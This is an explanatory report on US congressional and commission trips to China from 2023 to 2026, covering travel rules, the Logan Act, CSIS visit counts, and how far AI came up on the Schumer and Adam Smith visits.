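# US congressional delegations to China and artificial intelligence: aims, record and assessments

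## What a congressional delegation is and what it can do about AI

A congressional delegation, or codel, is an official trip by one or more sitting members of the US Congress. Members travel to see conditions for themselves, meet leaders and check on the work of federal agencies, according to *Quick Breakdown* (2025), a constituent newsletter from the office of Rep. King-Hinds. The State Department helps coordinate more than 500 of these trips in a typical year, according to two department officials quoted in The Washington Times (2026), but few now go to China. Since 2025, those that do have taken up artificial intelligence alongside older subjects such as trade and military contacts, though none has yet dealt with AI alone.

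AI is on the agenda partly because US and Chinese companies build the most capable models, and partly because Congress writes the law behind export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China. Another concern is loss of control, the risk that an advanced AI system acts in ways people can no longer oversee, correct or stop. Some members want Washington and Beijing to agree on "guardrails" against such risks, though officials use that word for very different kinds of limits or safety practices. Members visiting Beijing can ask about all of this in person, but what they can do next depends on travel and diplomatic rules that are much older than AI.

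### Who travels, and in what capacity

News reports often use "congressional delegation" for groups that contain no member of Congress. A staff delegation, or staffdel, consists of aides from committees or members' offices. Aides draft much of what members later say and vote on, so a staffdel can matter a good deal, but it attracts less notice. Isabella McCallum and Ryan Featherston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, keep a database of congressional travel to China and Taiwan. Their paper *The Decline of China and Taiwan Codels* leaves staffdels out of its figures, which therefore understate total contact between Congress and China.

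Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to study how trade with China affects US national security. The commission sends Congress an annual report with recommendations, but its commissioners are not members of Congress and cannot vote on bills or call congressional committee hearings. In July 2026 the commission traveled to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, its first trip to China since 2019. Li (2026) reported in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* that it planned to return every year. If it does, it may soon visit China more regularly than members of Congress do.

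On a privately sponsored trip, a nonprofit, company or other private body pays for the member's travel. According to the House Ethics Committee's *FAQs About Travel*, House members need the committee's written approval before they leave and must file their own form and the sponsor's more than 30 days ahead. The Senate Ethics Committee has barred senators and staff from trips that a lobbyist or foreign agent planned, arranged or requested. Congress tightened these rules in 2007, after the lobbyist Jack Abramoff had spent years treating lawmakers to trips such as golf excursions to Scotland.

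Scholars and former officials who visit China for a think tank hold no office, so the congressional rules do not apply to them. Their meetings are unofficial dialogue, in which nobody can commit a government. These visits sometimes overlap with congressional travel, because a think tank may invite a sitting member and pay the fare. For the member, that is a privately sponsored trip.

### Who approves the trip, who pays and what the public learns

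The Speaker of the House, the Senate's president pro tempore and two party leaders, and committee chairs in both chambers can authorize a codel without executive approval. The chambers can decide differently about the same event. When the Department of Homeland Security shut down on February 14, 2026, senators were at the Munich Security Conference as an official delegation. The House delegation was canceled because of the shutdown, but some of its members went at their own expense.

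Much of the money comes from a permanent appropriation, which the Treasury uses to buy whatever foreign currency the travelers need, so Congress does not vote funds trip by trip. The State Department frequently organizes the travel and lends staff, and the Defense Department may supply aircraft. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, describes these arrangements in *Disclosure of International Travel by Congress* (2024).

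Public disclosure covers little beyond spending in foreign currency. Under Title 22, §1754 of the U.S. Code, travelers report their spending within thirty days of returning, and the *Congressional Record* then publishes quarterly totals. The reports list each traveler's daily allowance, transportation, "other purposes" and total. They omit what the State and Defense Departments spent in support, the cost of Capitol Police protection and, arguably, anything paid in dollars. One recent report shows $117,075 for six House members and three aides who went to Italy. It lists $25,092 for "other purposes" under one congressman, Ron Estes, without explanation. His office told The Washington Times that the sum covered vans, parking, tolls and staff overtime for the whole group.

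The Congressional Research Service concluded that no single source identifies all the international travel of either chamber, and that nobody can establish the number of trips, the destinations or the full cost. An expense report for a trip to China can show that a senator spent yuan on a hotel, but not whether the senator visited an AI company or met beef importers. Evidence about the AI content of a visit has to come from members' own statements, journalists, and readouts, the short official summaries that each side publishes after a meeting. Each side can omit whatever it likes from its readout.

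### The embassy's part, and the host's

Once a trip is approved, the State Department's Congressional Travel Office notifies the embassy, compiles the itinerary and handles scheduling, according to the department's *Office of Regional, Global, and Functional Affairs*. At the destination, a "control officer" looks after the visitors. For example, under rules dating from 2017 at USAID (2022), then the US foreign-aid agency, the control officer built the schedule from the visitors' objectives and requests. After the visit, the aid mission reported what the delegation did, which questions needed follow-up and which projects seemed to interest it. In December 2025 Congress gave this work some statutory backing through a provision in the notes to the U.S. Code, which directs the Secretary of State to reaffirm to every diplomatic post the importance of congressional travel.

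Members largely choose which meetings to request. A delegation that wants to discuss the testing of AI models with Chinese regulators can request that meeting. If an itinerary has no AI meetings, the members may not have requested any, or the ministry or company may have refused, since an embassy can request a meeting but cannot compel one. Chinese technology firms declined to meet the USCC in July 2026, as Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*.

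A host that pays for the trip has even more influence, and US law restricts such offers. The Constitution's Emoluments Clause forbids federal officials to accept gifts from a foreign government without the consent of Congress. Congress has given limited consent in two laws. The Foreign Gifts and Decorations Act lets members accept some travel entirely outside the United States, which could include a train ride between two Chinese cities. The Mutual Educational and Cultural Exchange Act, known as MECEA, allows a foreign government to pay for a whole trip under an approved program. House members need no ethics approval for a MECEA trip, though they must list it on their annual financial disclosure. They may not bring family at the host's expense or combine the host's funding with private money, according to older guidance in the House Ethics Committee's *Travel Paid for by a Foreign Government*.

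China used this exchange law for years. Five programs dating from 1994 let Beijing pay all the expenses of congressional staff on trips to China, The Washington Times (2020) reported. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo ended all five in December 2020 and called them propaganda tools "disguised as cultural exchanges", DW reported in *US cuts China-funded government exchange programs* (2020).

### Why members cannot negotiate

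Members of Congress do not speak for the United States, though foreign officials often receive them with some ceremony. The Constitution gives the President the power to appoint ambassadors and to receive those of other countries. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that Congress has no power to open diplomatic relations. An understanding between a senator and a Chinese minister would not bind the President or the rest of the Senate.

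The Logan Act backs this division of powers with criminal penalties. Congress passed it in January 1799 in response to George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor who had sailed to France in 1798 on his own peace mission while the United States and France were close to war. Under the act, it is a crime for a US citizen, without the authority of the United States, to communicate directly or indirectly with a foreign government or its officers with the intent either to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US measures. The penalty is a fine, up to three years in prison, or both. The act exempts people who seek redress from a foreign government for an injury to themselves.

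Prosecutors have rarely used the Logan Act. The Justice Department's *The Logan Act* (2020), a formal opinion for the Attorney General, lists two indictments, one of a Kentucky farmer in 1803 over a newspaper article and one of a businessman in 1852 over a letter to the president of Mexico. Nobody has ever been convicted under the Act.

The Justice Department's lawyers also considered members of Congress, and read "authority of the United States" to mean the authority of the executive branch. Many congressional visits raise no problem, because the State Department consents to them by assisting them. Members may also ask foreign officials for information they need for legislative work. The lawyers' model was a 1975 visit to Cuba by Senator George McGovern, who reported that he had no authority to negotiate and "had come to listen and learn". The lawyers considered negotiation to be outside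 a member's legislative duties unless the executive approves it.

This opinion comes from the executive branch, whose power the Act protects, and others read the law more loosely. The dispute resurfaced in 2015, when 47 senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a later President or Congress could undo a nuclear agreement made by President Obama alone. Some commentators thought the senators had acted outside their legislative duties. Others replied that senators have official authority of their own, and that any prosecution would fail under modern free-speech rulings. The Congressional Research Service described both positions in *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015) and found no official penalty in this or earlier similar disputes.

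A member of Congress who visits China to discuss AI therefore runs little legal risk but faces a firm practical limit. The member may ask a Chinese laboratory how it tests its models and, with the State Department's support, tell a Chinese official that Congress worries about AI in nuclear command. But offering to relax chip controls in return for safety commitments would be a negotiation, and the member could not keep the promise.

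Members who want an agreement on AI have therefore appealed to the President. In September 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on guardrails and global standards for the most advanced models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats made a similar case for diplomacy that month in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

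### What members can do at home

Congress has considerable power over AI policy towards China and exercises nearly all of it in Washington. Export controls are the most direct example. The Commerce Department decides which chips need a license, but Congress can amend the statute that governs those decisions to tighten the controls, loosen them or take the choice away from the department. A member who comes home convinced that the controls are failing, or that they work, can introduce a bill in response.

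Members also have influence through the budget. Congress funds the officials who enforce chip controls, the diplomats who would staff any AI talks and the government scientists who test models. Laws that authorize the State Department's work can also set priorities for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Relations Reauthorization* lists regularly passing such laws as one way Congress can assert itself in foreign policy.

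Hearings and oversight are easier than legislation and happen far more often. Committees can question officials and company executives in public, demand reports and, in the Senate, hold up nominees. At a hearing in June 2026, for example, lawmakers of both parties backed keeping America's lead in AI over China (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Two State Department officials who work on congressional travel have argued that the impressions members form abroad directly influence hearings, oversight, funding decisions and confirmations. They are describing the value of their own office, so the claim needs independent evidence.

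Consent to treaties seems to be the strongest power, but it may be the least used for AI. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents can avoid that vote by using an executive agreement or a joint statement, which a successor can drop more easily. A first US-Chinese understanding on AI could well take one of those forms. Senators could still tell Chinese officials, more credibly than diplomats can, what the Senate would accept and what a later Congress might undo.

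### Five aims, and how to tell whether a visit met them

The reasons members and commissioners have given for going to China fall into five groups: learning about Chinese AI, passing messages on risk, reopening military communication, preparing summits, and winning trade access. These groups are meant to make visits easier to compare. No official list of this kind exists, and most trips have mixed several aims. Each aim needs its own test, because otherwise a friendly meeting with a senior leader would look like success at all five.

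*Learning about Chinese AI.* Of the aims, this one fits most easily within the law, and the USCC stated it most plainly. Its chair, Randall Schriver, said before the July 2026 trip that the commissioners were traveling to understand the relationship and had no plan to reset it. The vice chair, Mike Kuiken, complained that much of Washington's debate on China rests on assumptions "a few years out of date". AI was only one of the fields in which the commission sought meetings, alongside robotics and biotechnology, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Commission Departs for Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026). The better evidence of learning is a later bill, hearing question or report that relies on something the travelers found out in China, especially if it corrects a view they held before. A list of companies visited would be weak evidence, as would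 a traveler's statement that the trip was eye-opening. The commission's learning should be fairly easy to check, because the commission promised to put relevant findings into its published work, including the annual report.

A delegation can pass messages about AI risk to Chinese officials. A message has at least arrived if the Chinese readout mentions AI risk as well as the American one. This is weak evidence of success, because a phrase about cooperation on AI doesn't commit China to anything. It would mean more if a Chinese official answered the specific point, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons or reporting AI accidents. It would mean more still if the point appeared on the agenda of government talks, where officials can make commitments. Even then, the visit might deserve little credit if US diplomats were raising the same matter in the same months. In that case, only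 close timing or a direct acknowledgment could connect the result to the legislators.

*Reopening military communication* means restoring regular contact between the two armed forces to prevent accidents and misread intentions. It was a prominent theme of the House visit that Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, led in September 2025. Success is unusually easy to check because the contacts are events with dates, such as a call between defense ministers, a meeting of commanders or the restoration of a hotline. It would count as success on AI only if the officers discussed how each side uses AI in its forces and someone said publicly that they had.

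*Preparing summits.* Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, went to China in late summer 2026, a few weeks before a planned visit by Xi Jinping to Washington. A fair test of such a trip is whether officials on either side trace a specific contribution to it, such as an agenda item or a piece of agreed wording. To count as a result on AI, that contribution would have to concern AI. The summit taking place is not enough, because the two governments had their own reasons to meet. Summit preparation is the hardest of the five to verify from outside, since the people who know what a visitor contributed seldom publish it.

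*Winning trade access.* Daines has also pressed China to readmit US beef, as McCallum and Featherston note. Anyone can check the result by looking at whether China renews the registrations of American slaughterhouses and how much beef then appears in customs figures. This aim is unrelated to AI, but it can shape a trip on which AI comes up. During the same late-summer visit, Daines toured universities and technology companies in Hangzhou and Guangzhou. AI was probably discussed at those stops, but neither the itinerary nor a gain for ranchers would show how much.

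### The visits from 2023 to 2026

"Bipartisan" in the table means that both Republicans and Democrats took part, so a senator traveling alone does not qualify. A dash means that McCallum and Featherston do not describe the group's make-up. The table includes the USCC's trip for comparison, although it was not a codel.

| Date | Leader | Bipartisan |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Senator Chuck Schumer | Yes |
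| March 2025 | Senator Steve Daines | No |
| September 2025 | Representative Adam Smith | Yes |
| Earlier in 2026 | Senator Steve Daines | – |
| July 2026 | Randall Schriver and Mike Kuiken (USCC) | Yes |
| Late summer 2026 | Senator Steve Daines | – |

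## How often members of Congress travel to China

Sitting members of Congress made five trips to China between October 2023 and the late summer of 2026, compared with an average of nearly six a year in the 2010s. The best measure of this drop is a database at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that lists congressional delegations to China and Taiwan from January 2010 to September 1, 2026. McCallum and Featherston based their September 2026 paper on it.

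### How the count works

Scott Kennedy, who leads CSIS's work on the Chinese economy, presented the first version of the database in *Codels* in October 2023. His team found trips in House expenditure reports and other congressional records, in news reports, and on the websites of members and of organizations that arrange travel. They also asked some congressional offices who had gone. Because travel organizations are among the sources, the database appears to include privately sponsored trips as well as official ones.

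A "visit" is one member's trip to one destination. Members who travel more than once are counted only once in the number of members. In January 2013, for example, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, took five members from both parties to Shanghai, Beijing and Hong Kong. That trip counts as one delegation and five visits. Hong Kong and the mainland form a single category, so a member who went only to Hong Kong also counts as having been to China.

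Kennedy thought that including staff delegations would have raised the totals substantially. It would probably have raised them more for the 2010s than for recent years, making the fall look steeper, because aides stopped going too. E&E News found in June 2023 that no member or staffer had disclosed a visit since China reopened its borders that January. The South China Morning Post's *China may preoccupy US lawmakers and staff, but few travel there* described the same absence during an August recess, usually a busy month for staff travel.

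Kennedy warned that the database could be incomplete or wrong in places. His team could identify only one member of a ten-person Congressional Black Caucus delegation, its leader Marcia Fudge, and assumed that the other nine were House Democrats. The article also dates this trip to 2023, two years after Fudge left Congress. Errors of this size could change a total by a few visits but would not change the overall trend.

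### What the totals hide

McCallum and Featherston count 138 delegations to the two destinations, with 485 visits by 322 members. The averages in the table follow from their figures.

| | Mainland China and Hong Kong | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations | 64 | 74 |
| Member visits | 246 | 239 |
| Individual members | 190 | 187 |
| Average members per delegation | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Republican share of visits | 56% | 64% |
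| House share of visits | 81% | 77% |

The 190 members who went to China made an average of 1.3 visits each, so most probably went only once. Of the 322 members who went to China, Taiwan or both, 190 went to China and 187 went to Taiwan, so 55 went to both.

The party and chamber splits in visits to China roughly match the makeup of Congress. The House has 81 percent of the seats in Congress and accounts for 81 percent of the visits. Republicans account for 56 percent of the visits, about what one would expect if both parties were equally willing to go, since they held between 54 and 57 percent of House seats from 2011 to 2019, when most of the visits took place. Republicans have, however, gone to Taiwan more often than their numbers in Congress would suggest.

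The totals for China and Taiwan are similar, but Taiwan's have grown faster since 2023. By September of that year, CSIS had counted 59 delegations and 229 visits to China, all between 2010 and 2019, according to Qian and Thomas's March 2026 New York Times essay, *Washington Is Flying Blind on China*. By 2026, China's totals had risen by only five delegations and 17 visits, while Taiwan's had risen by 18 delegations and 64 visits.

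The five new delegations match the five known trips if a senator traveling alone counts as a delegation. Beijing Review reported that Senator Schumer's 2023 group had six members, three from each party. Representative Smith's 2025 group had four, and Senator Daines was the only member on his trip that year. The remaining six visits would then be from the two Senate trips of 2026, unless the database's maintainers also corrected some older entries.

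| Period | Delegations to China | Member visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2019 | 59 | 229 |
| 2020–2022 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 | 6 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 |
| 2026, to September 1 | 2 | about 6 |

On these figures, the rate fell from nearly six delegations a year to about one every sixteen months. In the 2010s, travel to China exceeded travel to Taiwan by the widest margin between 2013 and 2016 and then declined. Accounts differ on when the trips stopped. Kennedy wrote that Schumer's trip ended a gap of almost four and a half years, which would put the previous visit in the spring of 2019. A commentary in The Hill dates the last trip before the gap to August 2019, when Representative Dina Titus led a group marking forty years of diplomatic relations.

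### How many current members have seen China

About 32 percent of sitting members, 172 of 535, have traveled to China or Taiwan, according to McCallum and Featherston. The share who know China at first hand is much smaller.

Many of the 172 have been only to Taiwan. The 2026 paper does not count them separately, but Kennedy's article did. Of the 148 members then in office who had been to either place, 71, or 13 percent of Congress, had been to China. Since then, 13 more people have joined the list of members who have visited China. Even if all 71 were still in office, which the 2024 election makes very unlikely, the share today would be only about 16 percent.

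Most of that experience is also old. Between 11 and 15 members, at most 3 percent of Congress, took part in the trips since 2023. A member who last visited Shanghai in 2014 counts the same as one who went in 2025, although China's technology companies changed greatly in between. The count leaves out official trips before 2010 and any time members spent in China before their election.

### Why the visits fell

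China imposed strict quarantine rules on travelers in March 2020 and lifted them in January 2023, which is enough to explain why no members of Congress went in those years. But RANE's *Setting Expectations for the First U.S. Congressional Visit to China in Years* (2023) notes that visits were already falling before the pandemic as relations worsened. The Diplomat's *A US Congressional Delegation Just Visited China. More Should Follow* (2025) dates the decline to President Trump's first term.

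The pandemic also does not explain why travel stayed so low afterwards. Leaders of 12 Western countries visited China in the 13 months after Trump returned to office, compared with 19 in his entire first term, according to Semafor's *Data reveals scale of US allies’ China hedge under Trump*. Members of Congress were also still travelling elsewhere in Asia. They made more trips to Taiwan in 2021 than in any year for at least a decade, according to *A role for US Congress in Taiwan security* (Shattuck 2022).

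Worse relations could explain the early decline in travel. The timing fits, and the executive branch cut back in the same period. Secretaries of state went to China 16 times in President Obama's eight years and five times in Trump's first four, according to Foreign Policy's *U.S. Engagement With China in 3 Charts*. The yearly average fell by more than a third. But relations were also bad in 2023, when President Biden sent four cabinet secretaries to China before any member of Congress had gone, so tension between the governments evidently did not stop people who had a strong enough reason to go.

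Lack of interest in China does not explain the lack of travel either. Members introduced 376 bills concerning China in the first nine months of 2023, by the CSIS article's count, but none of them visited the country during that time.

Members and trip organizers told E&E News in 2023 that lawmakers were reluctant to visit China because of the political risk at home and doubts that a trip would achieve anything. Meetings with Communist Party officials could feature in attack ads, and 82 percent of Americans had an unfavorable view of China in 2022. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican who belonged to a caucus meant to build ties with China, was "not sure traveling to China is going to accomplish anything". Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, thought the contacts that mattered, at least on climate, were between the two countries' executive branches.

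The best evidence for this explanation is that members showed little interest in trips even when money and organization were available. Before the pandemic, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations had organized a congressional delegation every 12 to 18 months. A vice president of the group said its proposals for new trips in 2023 got "very, very little traction", and he called China "a very toxic topic" in Washington. Some politicians also attacked the trips directly. Days before Schumer left, Senator Rick Scott of Florida urged the House to pass a bill barring the use of public money for official congressional visits to China, NTD reported.

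Much of this case rests on people who want more travel. The National Committee arranges such trips, and Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers have an antidote for Washington's China panic*, which says that members saw constructive policy on China as a threat to their careers, argues for diplomacy. Fitzpatrick and Whitehouse had no such interest, but both questioned the value of the trips more than they feared the voters. The election calendar only partly supports the case. No member went in 2024, an election year, but two delegations had gone in 2026, also an election year, by September.

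*Chinese sanctions.* China has sanctioned at least nine members by name. In July 2020 it banned Senators Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz and Representative Chris Smith of New Jersey from entering the country because they had criticized its treatment of minorities and religious believers (Crux 2020). A month later it sanctioned them again, along with Senators Tom Cotton, Josh Hawley and Pat Toomey, in response to US sanctions on officials in Hong Kong and the mainland (McGregor 2020). China did not specify the terms of these later sanctions beyond an apparent travel ban (The Washington Times 2020).

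China sanctioned Representative Michael McCaul in April 2023, after he visited Taiwan. WBUR (2024) reported that by August 2024 China had also sanctioned Mike Gallagher, over Taiwan, and Representative Jim McGovern, a critic of Chinese rule in Tibet. In April 2025 China announced measures against more members of Congress over Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *China sanctions US congress members, officials and NGO heads*.

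The first bans came after travel had stopped, so they cannot have started the decline. Their direct effect is also small, since the nine banned members are less than 2 percent of Congress and some would not have gone anyway. Cruz said in 2020 that he had no plans to visit. Chris Smith, who had hoped to see Xinjiang and Hong Kong, said the ban did affect him, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Levels Retaliatory Sanctions on US Officials Over Xinjiang Measures*.

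The bans' indirect effect is harder to judge. Kennedy argued that they make other members less willing to travel and less confident that they can speak freely without retaliation. That is plausible, and China's detentions of foreigners and exit bans on some Americans probably add to the worry. Yet Adam Smith's delegation went to China five months after the sanctions of April 2025. China can also waive a ban. When Rubio, by then Secretary of State, sought to attend the Trump-Xi meeting in China in May 2026, Beijing apparently decided that its sanctions covered only his time as a senator.

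In 2026 Trump let an executive order lapse, which freed some Chinese and Hong Kong officials from US sanctions, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna, McGovern, and Meeks Lead Colleagues in Demanding the Trump Administration Explain* (2026). Beijing had presented several of its own measures as retaliation for such sanctions, so it now has less reason to keep them. If it lifted them and members still stayed away, the bans would look like a minor reason for their absence.

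The evidence suggests that worsening relations began the decline and the pandemic then stopped travel completely. Since then, political risk and low expectations seem to be the main reasons members have stayed away, though the number of trips doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Travel to Taiwan complicates this explanation because it also fell, even though a trip there carries little of the stigma of a trip to Beijing. Visits to Taiwan dropped from 39 in 2023 to 17 in 2025, with 14 in the first eight months of 2026.

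McCallum and Featherston suggest two possible reasons for the fall in visits to Taiwan. One is that the second Trump administration has been cooler towards Taiwan and wants to reassure Beijing. The other is the aftermath of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022, to which China responded with large military exercises. The first fits the dates better, because visits peaked the year after Pelosi's trip. If the White House can discourage trips to Taiwan, it may also be able to encourage trips to China, and four of the five recent delegations to China went after Trump returned to office.

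### What the count leaves out about AI

According to Kennedy's description, users can search the database by member, destination, party, chamber and year, but not by subject, so they cannot pick out the delegations that met AI researchers. The totals also count a short stop in Hong Kong the same as a week of meetings, and they do not show whether conversations were frank or limited to talking points. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who last went in 2019, told E&E News that many recent visitors had found their meetings "quite stilted and fraught", though he thought even those meetings had value.

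At most 17 of the 246 visits, made on five delegations, could have dealt with the large language models at the center of the current debate. The other 229 took place before 2020, nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members on those trips may have asked about facial recognition or China's 2017 national AI plan.

Finding out whether they did requires other records. Privately funded trips can be fairly well documented, because travelers must file disclosures with the ethics committees. For example, the papers from an Aspen Institute trip for 11 congressional aides in November 2019 list a session on China's energy and environmental problems.

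## The Senate visit of 2023 and the House visit of 2025

Six senators made the first of the five recent trips in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT appeared. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, led the group with Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican. The others were Republicans Bill Cassidy and John Kennedy of Louisiana and Democrats Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Jon Ossoff of Georgia, according to the Committee of 100 (2023), a nonprofit of prominent Chinese Americans. AI was already on Schumer's agenda at home. He confirmed the trip on September 13, right after a Senate forum on AI (Fu, *Schumer Confirms He Will Lead Senate Delegation to China*, 2023). But no published account of the visit shows that any of the senators raised AI in China.

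The senators landed in Shanghai on October 7 and planned to visit US companies there, according to Bloomberg's *US Senators Headed by Majority Leader Schumer Arrive in China* (2023). Two days later they spent 80 minutes with Xi Jinping in Beijing, 20 more than scheduled. Schumer told Xi that fair trade was the delegation's top priority. The group also pressed China on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, Russia's war in Ukraine, human rights and detained Americans, as Moritsugu reported in *U.S. Senate Majority Leader Schumer meets Chinese President Xi* (2023). Axios' *Schumer, U.S. senators meet China's Xi in latest diplomatic outreach* (2023) describes the trip as part of a wider effort to steady relations before a possible meeting between Xi and President Biden. Slodkowski and Chen reported that Schumer said afterward there had been "serious engagement".

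The Chinese readouts do not mention AI either. Yang's *Xi meets Schumer*, Xinhua's account of the Xi meeting, names climate change, drug trafficking and regional conflicts as areas for cooperation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with Delegation of U.S. Senate* (2023) covers Taiwan, Ukraine and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Foreign Minister Wang Yi probably came closest to AI when he demanded that Washington respect China's "development rights", a phrase that Moritsugu connects with US limits on trade and technology exports. Chips may have come up under that heading, but as a trade grievance rather than as part of a discussion about the risks of AI.

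The visit produced one quick result on another subject. Hamas had attacked Israel two days before the Xi meeting, and China's first statement had not condemned the killing. Schumer complained to Wang and then asked Xi directly for stronger words. Later that day a Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned acts that harm civilians. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Compelling China's President Xi To Strengthen Statement* credits him with the change, and the timing makes that plausible. The concession was small, since China only had to reword a statement.

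### The House delegation

Nearly two years passed before another group of members went. Adam Smith of Washington state prepared his trip through China's ambassador to the US, with whom he had dined twice, and David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, who wanted as many congressional delegations as he could get. *Rep. Adam Smith on Engaging China* (2025), the transcript of an event at the think tank CSIS six weeks after the visit, mentions both contacts.

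Smith took two fellow Democrats from the House Armed Services Committee, Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania and Ro Khanna of California. The only Republican was Michael Baumgartner, a first-term member from Washington state who sits on the Foreign Affairs Committee. Perdue warned that the members might "take some political hits" at home for coming, according to The Irish Times' *'We're still talking past each other'*. In November Smith said he was not aware that the trip had hurt Baumgartner. This is only one case, but it suggests that the political risk that kept other members away may be smaller than they feared.

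The delegation spent September 21 to 25 in Beijing and Shanghai. The table lists the main meetings and the subjects that news agencies and the delegation said were discussed.

| Date | Host | Subjects on record |
|---|---|---|
| September 21 | Premier Li Qiang | Trade, military communication, the gap between House visits |
| September 22 | Defense Minister Dong Jun | Military communication |
| September 22 | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Market access, critical minerals, fentanyl, TikTok |
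| September 23 | Foreign Minister Wang Yi | Further contact |
| September 25 | Shanghai Mayor Gong Zheng | Tariffs, the rules of the world economy |

The members also met two retired senior officials, representatives of US companies, and Zhao Leji, who chairs the National People's Congress, China's legislature. House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Leads Bipartisan Congressional Delegation to the People's Republic of China* lists all of these meetings but none with a Chinese AI company, laboratory or regulator.

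### What the members asked for

Most of the delegation came from the Armed Services Committee, but Smith told Li that trade and the economy were "on the top of the list" before saying he was "deeply concerned that our two militaries don't communicate more", according to Fortune's *U.S. lawmakers call for more military dialogue with China* (2025). Marianas Variety's *US House lawmakers make rare China visit to stabilize ties* also quotes him telling Li that six years was too long between House visits.

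In talks the next day with He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, the members asked for fair access to China's market, fewer non-tariff barriers and "meaningful actions" against fentanyl, and objected to China's limits on the supply of critical minerals, according to Transport Topics' *US Lawmakers Call for Fair Market Access in Rare China Visit* (2025).

When he met Dong Jun, Smith asked to "open up better the lines of communication" between the two defense establishments, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2025). Writing on X during the trip, Baumgartner also called for "increased regular direct communication" between the armed forces, and for Chinese help on fentanyl, Ukraine and Iran's nuclear program, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Baumgartner makes rare visit to China as part of bipartisan House delegation* (2025).

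Smith later said the three biggest subjects were China's economic practices, its territorial claims and its military buildup. He recalled an official, he thought Dong, explaining at length why China had a historical right to Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines also claims. Smith answered, "so what?" Even if the argument were correct, he said, China was risking a major international incident to prove a strength that nobody doubted. He also told the CSIS audience that China spied constantly on US embassy staff and kept them from working freely, more so than even the Soviet Union had during the Cold War. He complained separately, without giving details, about China's behavior in cyberspace.

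### What they said about AI

Smith's known remarks on AI during the trip are a few sentences from a press conference at the US embassy on September 23. He pointed to rapid change in "AI and drone warfare and cyber and space" and said its speed created a great "risk of a misunderstanding of capabilities on one side or the other". "I think there needs to be communication about that", he added. The Irish Times has the fullest version of the remarks. *US lawmaker warns of military 'misunderstanding' risk with China* (2025), an AFP report carried by Arab News, adds his hope that the two sides "don't stumble" into a conflict.

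He said more about nuclear weapons, telling reporters that China was expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, that the United States had the biggest, and that it was "dangerous for us not to be having regular communications" about capabilities and intentions. In Shanghai two days later, he repeated that "two of the largest nuclear powers in the world" needed to talk, according to another Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

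Smith mentioned AI to journalists, so his remarks do not show that he raised it with Dong or any other Chinese official. The delegation's closing statement lists fentanyl, trade barriers, territorial disputes, critical minerals and Ukraine as the concerns it put to Chinese officials. The list leaves out AI, but it also leaves out military communication, which the members certainly did raise, so AI may have come up in the military discussion with Dong. On the public evidence, AI was one of several reasons for the delegation's request on military communication.

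Other visitors that summer heard more about AI from Chinese officials. Paul Friedrichs, a retired general who had gone to China in August with a CSIS health-security group, told Smith at the November event that almost every senior official his group met was worried about AI and biotechnology making it easier for non-state groups to build biological weapons. Smith agreed that this would be a good subject for cooperation. Friedrichs's group had gone to discuss health, including biological threats, whereas Smith's had gone to discuss trade and defense, which suggests that AI comes up when a delegation's program includes a related subject.

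### How military communication can reduce risk

If a Chinese fighter collides with an American patrol plane, each government must decide quickly whether a pilot made a mistake or followed orders, and will be tempted to put its forces on alert while it finds out. The other side may read the alert as preparation for an attack. If the nearby commanders know each other and have a working phone line, one can tell the other that the collision was an accident and that the search planes taking off are unarmed. Officers who meet regularly can also agree in advance on how close ships and aircraft may come to each other, which the military calls deconfliction.

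Baumgartner told a dinner audience in Washington that Trump and Xi could already call each other, but that the officers below them had little regular contact. During the Cold War, American and Soviet officers had talked "all up and down the chain", so that an incident "didn't spin out of control", according to the Ripon Society's *Smith & Baumgartner Urge Bipartisan Approach to China Following Historic Trip* (2025). Contact at lower levels helps because a local commander can call off a patrol within minutes, while a president may not hear of an incident until both governments have made accusations that are hard to withdraw.

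The events of 2022 and 2023 show what can happen without such contact. The two militaries suspended communications in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan angered Beijing, and restored them only in November 2023, when Biden met Xi. In October 2023, during the suspension, a Chinese fighter came within 10 feet of an American bomber over the South China Sea, according to the US military. If the planes had collided, the two governments would have had to manage a deadly accident without their normal military contacts. This example comes from the Associated Press report of Smith's press conference, in Newsday (2025). Smith named no incident and spoke only of ships and planes "coming entirely too close to one another".

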